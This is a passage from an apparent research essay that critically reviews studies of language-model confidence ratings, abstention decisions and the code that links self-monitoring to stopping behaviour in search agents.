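The full test also gives a rough estimate. Four attempts and a final choice, without self-ratings, gained 5.4 of the 8.6 points. That leaves 3.2 points for the harness's other differences, including the ratings, the feedback and a different method of final selection.

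The ratings contain information about correctness. In the smaller test, the answer was right 76.7% of the time when the harness stopped after one attempt, compared with 42.6% when the stopping was random. Accuracy rose from 16% to 42% on low-confidence problems but slipped from 67% to 64% on high-confidence ones. This supports sending retries to the low-confidence problems, though they also had the most room for improvement. Even when a low rating correctly flags a wrong answer, it helps only if a later attempt succeeds and the final stage selects that attempt.

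The harness may not work as well with other models. Cao and colleagues checked the ratings of nine models for discrimination and calibration. Only Sonnet 4.6 passed every check, and it is also the only model they ran with the harness. Most of the others gave ratings that ranked answers fairly well but were badly calibrated, which a fitted boundary can partly correct.

Their title also overstates their evidence. Because low confidence doesn't consistently lead to longer reasoning, they conclude that models don't act on their ratings. But the Anthropic models often reasoned for less time when they were confident, which looks like some adjustment of effort. Reasoning length is also an imperfect measure of control, because some problems need more steps however confident the model is.

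### A judgement of learning in name only

Cao and colleagues call the first rating a feeling of knowing, which is reasonable, and the second a judgement of learning. But a judgement of learning predicts later recall, and the second rating is what psychologists call retrospective confidence. Cao and colleagues describe a separate confidence judgement at this point in Nelson and Narens's theory in their appendix.

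The mistake doesn't affect the accuracy figures, because the prompt defines the scale as running from a pure guess to certainty that the answer is correct, and the classifier fits its boundary to the numbers the model returns. But it matters to anyone who wants to cite the harness as evidence that models can make judgements of learning, because the model never has to predict what it will remember. The experiment therefore doesn't test MGV's algorithm for studying.

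### Models that act on their confidence

In other experiments, models do seem to use their confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each. In the first phase, the models had to choose an answer, and the researchers computed confidence from the probability of that answer. In the second, the researchers asked the same questions, added a fifth option to abstain, and prompted the models to be cautious.

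GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of questions, and its confidence in the first phase, when it couldn't abstain, predicted which ones. Confidence had about ten times the effect of a question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily a program could find relevant Wikipedia articles. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

The third phase tested causation by steering the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of questions. Steering it towards low confidence raised the abstention rate to 66.5%, and steering it towards high confidence lowered the rate to 7.0%.

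This shows that an internal direction controls abstention, but it is less clear that the direction represents confidence. The direction came from comparing questions on which the best answer was far more probable than abstaining with questions on which the margin was small. A direction that only meant "choose the fifth option" would also differ between these groups. The statistical analysis attributes 67% of the steering effect to a shift in probability between abstaining and answering, but because the model picks the most probable option, that shift is close to being the decision itself.

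The fourth phase adds a different kind of evidence. The prompt told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. Abstention depended on both the threshold and the confidence from the first phase, to about the same degree. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which it abstained half the time was roughly

threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both in percent. A model that followed the instruction exactly would switch when the threshold equalled its confidence. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o switched at a threshold of about 46%, so it abstained far more than the prompt required. Gemma barely abstained with the original wording, and the researchers had to try 20 paraphrases to find one that worked well.

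Confidence therefore influences the decision, but only loosely. Abstaining raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered from 63.7% to just 69.1%. Yet its confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 on a separate set of questions. If confidence in right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, answering only the 43.4% of questions with the highest confidence would give an accuracy of about 94%. GPT-4o seems not to use most of the useful information in its confidence when deciding whether to answer.

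Models also seem poor at adjusting to the penalty for errors. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and abstaining scores 0, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 90%. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty from 0 to 100 and found a negligible effect on models' behaviour, even though their stated confidence was often informative. Following a threshold given in the prompt may be easier for a model than working one out from the penalties.

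Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence also predicted abstention after controlling for token probabilities, although it was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. They suggest that models draw on a second, evaluative signal. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), however, reports that on factual questions, the decision to abstain explained about 35% of the variation in Gemma 3's stated confidence after controlling for correctness, while correctness explained only 0.2% after controlling for the decision. The model's rating may therefore reflect its inclination to commit to an answer more than the answer's quality.

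### Keep, withdraw or ask for a hint

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) uses 524 questions to try to measure monitoring and control separately in 20 models. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet that it was right. The main score is the share of wrong answers withdrawn minus the share of right answers withdrawn. A model that withdraws half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones scores 40 points, and one that withdraws both at the same rate scores zero.

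Eight models scored at least 15 points, led by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 39.4. Five kept nearly all of their answers. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers in five of the six question groups, even though nearly all of them were right. On 37% of its right answers, it both withdrew the answer and bet that it was correct, although both decisions should rest on the same estimate of whether the answer is right.

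According to Cacioli, the models that kept everything had monitoring but lacked control. But a model with no estimate of its own accuracy would also keep everything, so the score can't show whether monitoring or control is missing.

One group of 72 questions tested the control a model exercises before it answers. The model could answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit or decline for quarter credit. Sonnet 4.6 answered directly 98.6% of the time, which Cacioli interprets as monitoring without regulating. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked for hints on 13.9% of questions, and Cacioli classifies it as doing both.

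The payoffs may explain why Sonnet answered nearly everything directly. A hint can earn at most half a point, so answering directly is better whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Sonnet's score of 0.910 implies it got about 65 of its 71 direct answers right. Unless it could have identified the other six in advance, answering nearly everything was a good policy. A test of control needs more questions that the model is likely to get wrong.

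The choice to keep or withdraw an answer may also be a habit from training rather than a report of anything internal. Cacioli (2026), in *Before You Interpret the Profile*, accepts this objection and asks only whether the choice carries information about correctness. For four of the 20 models, including DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it carried no usable information. For the other 16, keeping an answer had a real but weak average correlation with being right (0.18).

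### An offered choice and an open-ended decision

Models use confidence to abstain from a question but ignore their own judgements when a search has failed. Part of the reason is probably that the prompt in the abstention experiments lists abstaining as an option, and the model has to pick something immediately. A search agent has to produce an action at every step, but it can always search again, and nothing in the basic prompt suggests giving up on the tool. Guan and colleagues' Countdown results fit this account, since most of their models never declined a puzzle unless the prompt invited them to.

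However, Zhang and colleagues' visible-count condition shows that offering a choice isn't enough to tie stopping to the evidence. After every result, the agent was prompted to choose whether to continue or answer. Qwen3-8B stopped more often, answering 42% of the time after one or two failed results, compared with 1% without help. But after four or five failed results, it answered only 13% of the time.

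The two tasks also need different signals. Confidence in a factual answer is available when the model chooses, and Kumaran and colleagues could read it from the hidden state just before the answer. Evidence that a search is stuck builds up over many steps. Displaying the count should have removed this difference, but it didn't help. Training may have taught models to decline questions when they are unsure but given them little practice at abandoning a tool after repeated failures.

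The studies had no models in common, so differences between models could also explain the results. A direct test would use one model for both tasks. Researchers could find a direction that makes the model abstain from factual questions, steer along it during a failing search, and see whether the model stops sooner. If it didn't, the two decisions would probably depend on different mechanisms. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether their account applies to extended reasoning, where a model must decide when to backtrack or abandon an approach.

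### Specifying the link

In MGV, the recall algorithm stops once the FOK counters favour giving up, so reaching that conclusion and acting on it are one event. A language model that writes its own next step may conclude that it should give up and still continue. Stopping followed Zhang and colleagues' five-result rule far more closely when the program applied the rule than when it was only in the prompt, where the model could ignore it.

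The link from signal to action needs its own specification. It should state how successive estimates combine, what resets the total, what threshold triggers an action, and whether the model can override that action. In the enforced rule, a useful result resets the count, the threshold is five, and the model can't override the program because it no longer has any search actions. MGV specifies thresholds but not what can enforce them.

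So far, this link is often ordinary code outside the network. Cao and colleagues use a classifier and a retry loop, and Oh's version of the Flavell loop compares an average rating with 0.85. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and automatically searches for versions of the surrounding program that make agents act on whether a task is feasible. The code can be simple. Zhang and colleagues found that a keyword reader could pick up most models' judgements from the reasoning they already write, with little or no loss of success and no extra calls.

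Code that links monitoring to control is easy to inspect and hard for the model to ignore, but it applies the same rule even when an exception is justified. Training could build the link into the network, though rewarding correct answers may not be enough. Search-R1 is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to search and answer questions. When its tool was failing, it used its whole budget on 45% of questions. Compared at the same step, it was no more likely to answer if the tool had been failing for longer.

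Before building either kind of link, an engineer should check that a missing link is the problem. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) proposes a way to do this for agents on long tasks. It compares the agent with a reference program that receives the same observations and updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. It also measures how long the agent takes to detect a hidden problem and how often it acts after detecting one. The monitor needs work if detection is late, but a better monitor won't help if the agent describes the problem promptly and then carries on as before.
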